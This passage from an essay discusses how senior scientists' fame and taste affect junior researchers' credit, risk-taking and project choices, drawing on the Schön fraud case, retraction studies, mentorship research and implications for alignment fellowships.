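In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, one of whom said that readers of a joint paper notice the name they know, even if it comes last.

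Readers may have a sensible reason to credit the professor. Suppose they believe a certain professor has big ideas five times as often as the average student. If all they know is that the professor and a student made a breakthrough together, they will put the odds at five to one that the idea was the professor's, a probability of about 83%. Even if that is right on average, they will give too little credit to every student who did have the idea.

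Losing credit to a famous professor matters more on a long shot because the reward for success has to make up for the likely failure. Suppose a student values success on a safe project at 1 and a breakthrough at 10. With an 80% chance of success, the safe project is worth 0.8 on average. With a 10% chance, the long shot is worth 1.0, so the student should choose it. If the professor's fame halves the student's credit for a breakthrough, the long shot is worth 0.5 and the safe project is the better choice.

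Readers probably discount the student's part more in a breakthrough than in a safe project, which makes the long shot less attractive to the student. A safe project mainly shows competent work, which people readily believe the student did, but a breakthrough also shows judgement about what to try, which they are more inclined to attribute to the professor. The students who took the bigger risk therefore probably lose the most credit to the Matthew effect.

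A famous name also gets work noticed, which Merton recognised as a benefit to science. If a student's breakthrough has a 30% chance of attracting attention alone and a 90% chance with a well-known co-author, the student gains from the partnership even with half the credit. An unknown student therefore has more to gain from a famous sponsor than a student whose work would get attention anyway. The benefit can also last beyond the project. Xing and colleagues cite research on a "chaperone effect", in which people who have published in a journal with a senior mentor are more likely to return to it later as the author in charge of a paper.

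Prizes and money can also go to someone other than the person who took the risk. Germer got no share of Davisson's Nobel Prize. Karikó shared a Nobel Prize with Weissman, but Penn owned the patent on the modified RNA. They tried to buy it, but another company got it. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn earned about $1.2 billion from the vaccines.

### When the result is false

People expect a successful long shot to be surprising and hard to repeat, so a false one can go undetected for a while. Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs reported making organic materials behave as superconductors and lasers, and finally making transistors out of single molecules. He produced a paper every eight days on average between 1998 and the summer of 2001 (Goodstein, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon*).

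*Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) described his senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, as widely respected. Batlogg's name must have helped get a hearing for claims that people would otherwise have doubted, which is one purpose of a sponsor's name. When Bell Labs announced an investigation in May 2002, the *New York Times* story featured Batlogg's role, according to *May 21, 2002* (2012), a recollection by a member of the investigating committee.

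Other groups had tried for some time to reproduce the results and failed. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) says that physicists wondered if the technique was just extremely hard to master. Schön applied a crucial insulating layer with a machine in his old laboratory in Konstanz, Germany, where his Bell colleagues couldn't easily watch. Managers heard about problems in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness. The following spring, physicists noticed that graphs in different papers were suspiciously similar, even in their random noise.

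In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations against Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs and found misconduct in 16. In a paper on a superconducting plastic, one curve was another multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Schön had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of his most significant results. He had deleted almost all the original data, and no working device survived. Bell Labs fired him immediately after the investigation.

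The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct but found their wider responsibility hard to judge. Beasley and colleagues wrote that co-authors "implicitly endorse the validity" of a paper, but found no accepted standard for how much each one should check. They considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work, rather than holding every author responsible for everything, and concluded that most had met their responsibilities. They left one case open because they felt unqualified to settle it.

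According to Physics Today, the committee accepted that Batlogg, Schön's senior co-author, had acted properly once people brought him explicit concerns, but wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional checks for such extraordinary results. Arthur Hebard, a physicist at the University of Florida, found it hard to understand why Batlogg had never gone to Konstanz to watch Schön work. Salon (2002) reported that Batlogg "mostly said nothing at all" while Schön defended the work. Batlogg later accepted responsibility as a co-author, said he had asked for more data at the time, and promised stricter checks in future. By then he had moved to a post at ETH Zürich, a leading Swiss university.

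Goodstein thought that collaborations would break down if scientists had to monitor each other's work. Christian Kloc, another co-author, grew the pure crystals for the experiments. He also sent crystals to groups around the world and couldn't watch what they all did with them. That is a good defence for a supplier of crystals but a much weaker one for a sponsor, who vouches for a junior's work to people who can't judge it themselves and takes part of the credit if it succeeds.

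Schön deserved to lose his job, but false results can also harm honest co-authors, and juniors suffer most. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) examined how a retraction affects citations to the co-authors' earlier papers. Eminent co-authors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost a substantial number, especially if they had worked with someone eminent.

Jin and colleagues suggest that readers work out who was probably to blame for a retraction. For example, readers might think that an eminent scientist makes a serious mistake in 1% of papers and an unknown one in 5%. If two unknown scientists retract a paper together, readers have no reason to blame one more than the other. If an unknown and an eminent scientist retract one, readers will be about 84% sure that the unknown was at fault. A junior with a famous co-author can therefore get less credit for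 a success and more blame for a mistake.

Retractions can also drive people out of science. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, followed 14,579 authors of papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors within three years of their first paper were much more likely to leave at that point. Many young researchers soon stop publishing anyway, but when Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the 14,579 with similar people who had no retraction, those with retractions left earlier.

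Some authors whose papers were retracted had committed fraud. Only about a quarter of the papers were retracted for honest mistakes, and authors were more likely to leave at the time of the retraction if it was for misconduct or plagiarism. Most retractions attracted no public attention, but authors left earlier when theirs did. A famous sponsor could make this worse for an honest junior researcher, because the sponsor's name makes a mistake more newsworthy.

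After the scandal, Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer files and cross out old entries instead of overwriting them. It also made them post manuscripts on an internal server for colleagues to comment on. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, remembered when its internal reviews were far stricter than those at universities.

These checks would also help an honest junior researcher whose project failed. Dated records that a sponsor has read can show how hard the junior worked, which outsiders can't see in Gross and Bergstrom's model. The sponsor can then defend the junior against people who want results sooner, and let anyone with doubts see the data.

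### What a sponsor could promise

A promise of longer funding is the obvious way to reduce career risk. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* offers some direct evidence for it, though more for tenured professors than for untenured ones. The most useful promise to a junior researcher is therefore probably a salary after the project fails, when they need time to produce something else. This is an inference that the experiment with a guaranteed extra year would test.

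In the lab with ten students, each is working on a four-year long shot with a 10% chance of success. If the professor promises another year's pay to everyone whose project fails, the lab will need about nine extra years of salary. On a fixed budget, it could then start only eight students, and its chance of at least one success would fall from 65% to 57%. A sponsor who accepts that reduction has taken on some of the students' risk, but one who only promises to "do what I can" may not have taken on any.

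Agreed stopping points could make the promise cheaper. Suppose 100 students each start a long shot, and ten of the projects would succeed if continued. At the end of each of the first two years, every remaining student runs an agreed test that catches 60% of the projects that would fail and never stops one that would succeed. After one year 54 students would stop, and about 22 more would stop after two. Only 14 would spend four years on a failure, compared with 90 without the tests. If each test also wrongly stopped one in ten of the projects that would succeed, about eight would succeed instead of ten.

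Real tests may be much worse than that, and a sponsor who loves an idea may ignore a bad result. What the tests measure also matters a great deal. Penn in effect used Karikó's success in winning grants to decide whether to stop backing her, which gave the university no evidence about whether mRNA could work. A better test would be an experiment that the senior and junior researchers describe in writing before they know the result. The evidence for this is arithmetic and Karikó's case, which is weaker than the evidence for longer funding.

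The right to take a project elsewhere protects a junior researcher when the sponsor leaves or loses interest. Karikó's case is good evidence that moving a project can save it, but one case can't show how often that happens. To be useful, the right would have to include data, materials and permission to continue under the junior researcher's own name. The terms should also settle who owns any patent, because Karikó and Weissman could continue their research without controlling what Penn did with the invention.

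The sponsor and the junior researcher can also agree on credit early, by writing down whose idea the project was and who will be first author. A note written before anyone knew the outcome is more convincing than praise given afterwards. It won't stop readers from remembering the famous name, but the sponsor can show it to a hiring committee. If the result later proves false, the note and the laboratory records can help show who did what, which might spare an honest junior researcher some of the blame that Jin and colleagues found.

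A professor with two students and one three-year grant can't credibly promise all this, because the grant may run out first. A department or a funder can make the promise by guaranteeing the extra year itself and naming a second person who will take over if the sponsor leaves. MATS already does part of this by paying its fellows itself, but a fellow who chose a long shot has to hope that whoever decides on the extension will recognise good work on a project that failed.

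## Whether a senior researcher's taste narrows what juniors try

A junior researcher may never attempt their boldest idea because they have decided it isn't worth mentioning, even if they have a guaranteed salary, a fair claim to the credit and the right to take a project elsewhere. This can happen without a senior researcher rejecting the idea, and an idea that nobody mentions leaves even less of a record than a failed project.

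### Narrowing without a veto

In the earlier example, all ten of the lab's projects assume that one protein causes a disease. An applicant who suspects an infection instead will probably end up somewhere else, because the professor has thirty applications for one place and sensibly prefers people who already know about the protein. Applicants to an alignment fellowship face a similar filter when they apply to a stream whose mentors already have an agenda. Refine removed the mentors' agendas but still recruited through the communities that already supplied the field.

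If the applicant gets in, the professor offers a choice of projects, all on the protein, because the lab has samples, equipment and grant money for that work. The student is free to propose something on infections, but would have to plan it alone and find the money, while a project from the list can start on Monday.

Over the next few months the student learns what the professor enjoys. The professor spends an hour asking eager questions about a labmate's new result on the protein, but stays politely silent after a visitor's talk on infections. So the student brings protein results to the weekly meeting and saves the other idea for later. MATS tells its fellows that they should understand a mentor's view but need not accept it, though this does little for an idea the fellow has already shelved.

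Eventually the student needs a letter of recommendation. The professor can describe work on the protein in detail and compare it with that of twenty earlier students, but knows too little about infections to do the same for work on them. Even a generous letter about infection work would be vaguer, and a hiring committee may mistake vagueness for doubt. A student who foresees this has one more reason to stay with the protein.

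Four mild preferences can together have much of the effect of a veto, even though nobody here has behaved badly and no single step matters much. If an idea that suits the lab has a 90% chance of getting through each of the four steps, and an idea that doesn't suit it has a 70% chance, then 66% of the suitable ideas survive all four, compared with 24% of the others. These percentages are invented for illustration.

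A senior researcher can also affect which ideas a junior has. After five years in a cautious lab, a student may come to believe that a project with a one-in-ten chance of success is irresponsible, and still believe it when they have students of their own.

### Picking up an attitude to risk

Researchers have measured this last effect more directly than the others. Shibayama and colleagues used a survey and publication records to compare the risk-taking of doctoral students in the Swedish life sciences with that of their supervisors. According to Briefly's *PhD students' taste for risk mirrors their supervisors'*, 1,223 students in medical science programmes at seven universities answered the survey. One question was how likely they were to join a safe project that guaranteed a paper in a middling journal, compared with a risky one that was less likely to succeed but could lead to a paper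 in a top journal.

Bolder supervisors had bolder students, and the resemblance was closer when supervisor and student met more often. Differences between supervisors accounted for about 25% of the variation between students, a correlation of about 0.5. If attitudes to risk follow a bell curve, about 72% of the students of a supervisor more cautious than five in six of their colleagues would be more cautious than the average student. The resemblance lasted for ten years, even after students had left the university where they trained and changed subjects.

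Students may resemble their supervisors because cautious students choose cautious ones. Shibayama and colleagues tested this by comparing students who were alike in other respects, and got consistent results. They also found that among students whose supervisor changed partway through, those who had spent longer with the first supervisor resembled that person more and the replacement less. If students had only picked like-minded supervisors, the resemblance should be about as strong after one year as after three. This is good evidence that students learn the attitude, although some may part sooner from a supervisor whose attitude they dislike, which would produce the same pattern.

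A commenter on Slashdot's excerpt from a news report about the study distrusted answers to a simplified, hypothetical choice. The publication records partly address that objection. A bigger limitation is that the survey's risky project is only mildly risky. Students who would accept a lower chance of publication for a better journal might still refuse to spend four years on something that will probably yield nothing.

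Students can learn boldness from a supervisor as easily as caution, and each generation passes on only part of what it learned. If the correlation between supervisors' and students' caution is 0.5, a very cautious supervisor's students will on average be half as far from the norm as the supervisor, and their own students a quarter as far. Imitation alone therefore won't make a field steadily more cautious. Something else would have to push each generation in the same direction, such as cautious labs winning more grants and training more people.

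Juniors seem to copy some other habits less closely. In *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand compared how often doctoral candidates and their supervisors made papers free to read and shared their data. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24. Supervisors may influence juniors more through their attitudes than through their publishing habits, or juniors and supervisors may choose each other more for similar views on risk than for similar views on data sharing.

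*Mentorship and creativity* (2022) found that creative mentors had more creative protégés only when the protégés had a lot of autonomy and room to explore during the PhD. If that is right, a creative professor who hands students finished questions passes on little creativity. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama, who also worked on the Swedish study, found that early-career scientists who spent more time preparing a topic, including choosing the question, later did more novel work. Time spent producing results had the opposite effect. Both effects lasted more than ten years after the scientists had moved to other topics.

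Having juniors pick from a senior researcher's list of projects has a drawback, even when the projects are good. A student who always starts from somebody else's question may finish sooner but get less practice at coming up with questions, the part of research that long shots depend on most.

*Development of originality under inbreeding* found that junior life scientists in Japan picked up originality, and the practices behind it, from their PhD supervisors. The effect was stronger for those who were academically "inbred", meaning roughly that they built their careers where they had trained. This helps juniors whose supervisors are original, but a department that hires its own graduates depends heavily on how original its supervisors are.

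### How far to stray from a mentor's subject

Several groups have studied the narrower question of whether juniors do better when their topics overlap with their mentor's or diverge. Their findings seem to conflict.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, found that protégés do their best work when they leave the mentor's topics and write only a small part of their papers with the mentor. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) explains how they accounted for the possibility that the best mentors attract the best students. Using records of 37,157 scientists, they grouped mentors who had the same field, equally prestigious universities, and the same numbers of students, papers and citations. One mentor in each group later won a major prize, and they compared the mentors only over the years before the prize.

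Students of the future prizewinners were almost six times as likely as the other students to become "superstars", defined as winning major prizes, joining the National Academy of Sciences and being among the most cited quarter of their field. But they published fewer papers and received fewer citations for the first ten years, and pulled ahead only in the second decade. The most successful students had trained under a future prizewinner and then worked on something else.

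Uzzi thinks the mentors passed on know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to find a good question. If so, a junior can learn a senior's taste without taking up the senior's subject, and gains most by doing so. But the method can't entirely rule out that able students noticed which of two seemingly similar professors was the brilliant one and chose to work with that one.

Ding, Liu and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*. They studied 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained in 5,632 laboratories between 1985 and 2009, and found that those who stayed closer to their adviser's research got more funding early in their careers. Ding and colleagues also attributed this to know-how, which is easier to pass on when two people work on the same things.

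An earlier version of the study followed 15,271 scientists through their first ten years of running a laboratory. Ding and colleagues compared people who had trained in the same lab, and looked at what changed when an adviser won a major award. Scientists whose work overlapped more with their adviser's had more funding and published more papers, but there was only weak evidence that their work was more influential and none that it was more disruptive. The benefit also shrank as the adviser's status rose, perhaps because grant reviewers credit a famous adviser with any idea in the adviser's subject, much as readers of a joint paper do. Another possible reason, for which the published version has suggestive evidence, is that adviser and former student compete.

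Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, found that the best place was in between. They covered more than 500,000 mentor–mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they drew a network of both people's papers and linked two papers whenever a later one cited both. The topic distance is

L = Σ d(*e*, *r*) / (|*E*| × |*R*|),

where *d* is the smallest number of links between a mentee's paper *e* and a mentor's paper *r*, the sum runs over every such pairing, and |*E*| and |*R*| are the numbers of papers each person wrote. Mentees' citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell, in all three fields. A second measure, which compared the wording of titles and abstracts and ignored citations, gave the same shape.

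Xing and colleagues also divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, on which the mentor published more than on their typical topic, and secondary ones. In chemistry, about 37% of mentees drew more citations than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics but not in the primary ones. Only 1% did so in the primary topics alone, and 2% did so in both. The mentees who eventually surpassed their mentors tended to start in the secondary topics and branch out from there.

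| Study | Whom it followed | Measure of success | What went with most success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | 37,157 scientists across the sciences | Prizes, academy membership and citations over a career | Different topics, few joint papers |
| Ding and colleagues | 11,289 American biomedical scientists | Early-career funding | High overlap |
| Xing and colleagues | Over 500,000 pairs in three fields | Citations over careers of 30 years or more | Moderate divergence |

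Much of the disagreement is probably about when to measure. The researchers Xing and colleagues followed got the fewest of their early citations from topics new to them, and those topics took about twenty years to bring in more citations than their mentors' primary topics. Anyone who stopped counting after ten years would conclude that juniors should stay close to their mentors' topics. Grant committees have to judge a new lab head on work they can already see, and they may trust someone who is plainly continuing what a successful lab was doing.

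All three results could hold for the same group of people. For example, 100 juniors might stay close to their mentors' subjects, with 60 winning enough funding to keep a laboratory, while 100 others stray and only 40 do. Among those who keep a laboratory, 5% of the close group and 10% of the strays might make a major discovery. Staying close would then look better in a study of early funding, by 60 to 40, while a study of long careers would find the strays twice as successful. The strays would make four major discoveries and the others three, but twenty more of the strays would fail to keep a laboratory.

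The career risk is hard to see in the long-run studies because Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers and, for their main results, careers of 30 years. They acknowledge that they couldn't count people who tried to become independent early and then left academia. A mentor can therefore accurately tell a student only that moderate divergence did best among scientists who stayed in academia.

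The field probably matters too. A biomedical scientist who leaves an adviser's subject may also lose the cell lines, the animals and the techniques, whereas Ma and colleagues combined fields in which juniors lose very different amounts by leaving. And if a moderate distance from the adviser's subject is best, whether more or less overlap would help depends on whether juniors in that field usually wander too far or stay too close.

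Computer science is the closest of these fields to alignment. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) followed 3,401 computer scientists for at least five years after the PhD. The 57% who almost immediately stopped writing papers with their adviser averaged 2,311 citations at five years, compared with 1,924 for the 34% who tapered off and 1,622 for the 9% who carried on as before.

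Graduates who kept working with their advisers had more successful advisers, which fits the finding that overlap is worth less under a star. But those who stopped had already written a larger share of their doctoral papers without the adviser, 51% compared with 31%, so they may have been more independent from the start. These figures are not enough reason for advisers to stop working with every student at graduation.

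Working on a mentor's subject also doesn't make a project cautious. Shockley's group at Bell Labs pursued a very long shot on a subject that Kelly had suggested, and a student can leave a mentor's field for something safe. These studies show where juniors ended up working, but they can't show which projects the juniors would have tried under somebody else.

### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, gives better evidence that a senior researcher can keep ideas out of a field without refusing any. It studies what happened after the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61.

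To find out what happened to each star's subject, Azoulay and colleagues started with the papers the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, a program collected the articles closest to it in subject, using keywords, titles and abstracts but ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. This gave 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

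After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published about 9% more. Collaborators write only about 11% of a typical subfield's papers, so for every 100 papers published before the death, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97.

The extra papers came mostly from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals within it. These newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, but they drew on more recent research and mostly didn't cite the star. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers, while the number of little-cited papers fell slightly, if it changed at all. This counts against the view that the stars had mainly been keeping out poor work.

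Few of the stars were in a position to block newcomers' grants or papers. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had served on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three had edited journals. But more newcomers arrived after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging such a person was enough to deter outsiders. Blocking may still have played a part, since fewer newcomers entered when the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, although some of those differences could be due to chance.

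Most of these outsiders were established scientists. People publishing for the first time wrote only about 1% of the articles in these subfields, so the study doesn't measure what happens to a student in the star's own lab. But if a professor with a job elsewhere hesitates to challenge a star, a student whose salary comes from that star has more reason to hesitate.

The former collaborators' decline is harder to interpret. They may have lost their best source of ideas, as the earlier study of stars' co-authors suggested. They may also have been working on the star's problems all along and felt free to move to their own. Counting papers within the subfield can't distinguish between these explanations.

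It is also unclear whether science gained when stars died. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded that stars tend to stay on top "a bit too long", but the later version is more guarded. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work on the star's subject replaced work they would have done on other subjects. A young field may also need someone to keep it focused on a few shared problems, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for the older ones. So an active, dominant researcher may deter people more than an ageing one.

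### What the filter is good for

Defenders of senior taste reply that most unusual ideas are bad, and that a filter should be judged by the failures it prevents as well as the successes it loses. If 100 students each had an unusual idea and five of the ideas would work, a senior researcher who judged ideas correctly 80% of the time would approve four good ones and 19 bad ones. About one in six of the 23 students who went ahead would succeed, instead of one in twenty. The filter would save 76 students from years on a hopeless project and lose one success.

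That is a good tradeoff for the students, and probably for the field, unless the lost idea was worth more than the other four together. But it depends heavily on the senior's judgement. A senior who was right only 60% of the time would approve 41 ideas, of which three, or about one in fourteen, would work. That is not much better than letting everybody try.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide one of the few figures for AI safety in *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge research proposals. The models chose between two proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the test compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

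The 77% measures agreement with other experts, not how often experts pick the research that turns out better, because the labels are opinions too. Two experts who each picked the better proposal 87% of the time, and made unrelated mistakes, would agree 77% of the time. Two experts with no insight might agree just as often if they had trained together and liked the same sort of proposal. A high rate of agreement among the field's seniors could therefore come from good taste or merely shared taste, and we would have to follow the proposals for years to find out which.

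Even so, 77% is far from unanimity. When one expert prefers the safer of two proposals, there is a fair chance that another would prefer the riskier one, so a junior whose idea gets a cool reception has some reason to ask someone else. The figure is less reassuring about ideas that juniors never write down, because no second expert sees them.

### A second mentor

The obvious remedy is to give juniors more than one senior to ask, but its effect depends on whether one senior's approval is enough. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas would work, and two seniors each judge ideas correctly 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. If a junior needs only one of them to approve, on average about 39 ideas go ahead and 4.8 work. If both must approve, about 7 go ahead and 3.2 work.

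The sixteen ideas that proceed only because a second senior researcher disagreed with the first have a one-in-twenty chance of success, the same as unscreened ideas. Those odds are worth taking when an attempt lasts two weeks, as many alignment experiments do. They are poor odds for a four-year doctorate, so a student planning one might want both seniors to approve. Thompson and Ritchie needed only one director at Bell Labs to approve buying a computer, whereas the members of a thesis committee usually have to agree.

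Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, looked at whether extra supervisors help. They used records of 95,502 people who took PhDs between 1945 and 2000 in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry, and measured success by how many doctoral students each person went on to supervise. Each extra supervisor cut the odds of never supervising anyone by more than a quarter, and raised the expected number of students by about 29% among people able to get a professor's post. In nearly all cases, an extra supervisor meant having two instead of one.

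They then measured how different the supervisors were for 9,296 people who had two. They traced each supervisor's own supervisors back to a common ancestor and scored the pair as 1 − 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of steps between them. The score is 0 if one had supervised the other, 0.5 if they had shared a supervisor, and 1 if they had no common ancestor. Going from 0 to 1 raised the odds of never supervising anyone by about 14% and, among those who could get a post, raised the expected number of students by about 7%.

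Wuestman and colleagues call dissimilar supervisors a "high-risk, high-gain" strategy and recommend a back-up plan, much like Tlsty's rule of two projects. The effects are small, and the increase in failures is barely statistically significant. Academic ancestry is a crude guide to how people think, and training many students is not the same as doing bold work. Able students may also find it easier to get a second supervisor. This is at best suggestive evidence that two supervisors widen the choice of projects.

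In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) followed 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had a graduate mentor and then a postdoctoral one. They measured how similar the scientists and their mentors were by comparing the wording of abstracts they had published separately before the postdoc ended. Success again meant training researchers of one's own, which about 60% of the scientists never did.

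Liénard and colleagues found that trainees were more likely to succeed if their graduate and postdoctoral mentors did different work, and if their own work resembled the postdoctoral mentor's. They describe successful trainees as combining what they learned from both mentors. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that having dissimilar mentors helps, because resemblance to the graduate mentor was associated with success in a simple comparison but added nothing to the full statistical model.

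Wuestman and colleagues found that having mentors unlike each other made failure more likely, while Liénard and colleagues found that it made failure less likely. This may be because the first study looked at mentors who supervised a student together, and the second at mentors a student had one after the other. Two supervisors of one thesis have to agree on it, and if they come from distant traditions, the student may satisfy neither. Someone who moves to a new mentor after the PhD already has a degree and some papers, and can apply the old methods to the new mentor's problems without the first mentor's permission. The two studies also covered different fields, and Liénard and colleagues followed only people who had reached a postdoc.

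Lighter arrangements may also help keep a supervisor's taste from narrowing what students try. In Sweden, students' attitudes to risk matched their supervisors' less closely when they also had mentors outside the lab, according to Slashdot's excerpt. Xing and colleagues found that mentees did better the more collaborators they shared with their mentor, though not if they kept writing papers with the mentor for too long. A professor can also start a student on one of the lab's side interests, where the professor has less reputation at stake and the student is more likely to end up knowing more than the professor. Mentees of people who worked on many topics had somewhat less impact, so a mentor's wide interests alone did not seem to help.

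Alignment fellowships are short, so the easiest way for a junior researcher to avoid picking up only one mentor's taste is probably to work under two mentors with different views, one after the other. The second mentor would help less if they shared the first's assumptions, so a fellow choosing a second mentor might ask which of those assumptions that person rejects.
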